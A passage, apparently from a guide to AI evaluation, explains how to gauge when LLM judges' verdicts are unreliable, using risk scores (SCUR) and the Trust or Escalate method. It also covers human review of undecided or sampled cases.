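The simpler measure provides most of the benefit, and the extra signals add a few points. These signals help most when the judges agree, since judges with correlated errors can be unanimous and wrong. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge picked the wrong answer, but the verdict was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, so it received a risk score of 0.967 out of 1. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are less certain because each test used fewer than 100 items.

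SCUR ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a verdict is correct, and recommend using the scores to decide which cases people should review first.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that guarantees a level of agreement with people that the evaluator chooses, such as 80%, though only for the accepted verdicts as a group. The method accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence meets a threshold set using human-labelled examples. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no judge is, the method gives no verdict.

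Jung and colleagues' approach exceeded 80% agreement with people on a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached that level. It gave verdicts on almost 80% of the cases, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral 7B. The approach escalates cases from one model to another, not to people, but an evaluator could send the cases left undecided to human raters. With 1,000 comparisons, people would judge about 200, and up to 160 of the models' 800 verdicts could still differ from human ratings.

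The guarantee holds only for cases similar to the labelled examples, so a new model or a new type of question needs new labels. The accepted cases are easier than average, so a win rate based only on them could favour a model that does well on easy questions. An evaluator who reports an average should therefore include the human verdicts on the difficult cases and have people check a random sample of the accepted ones.
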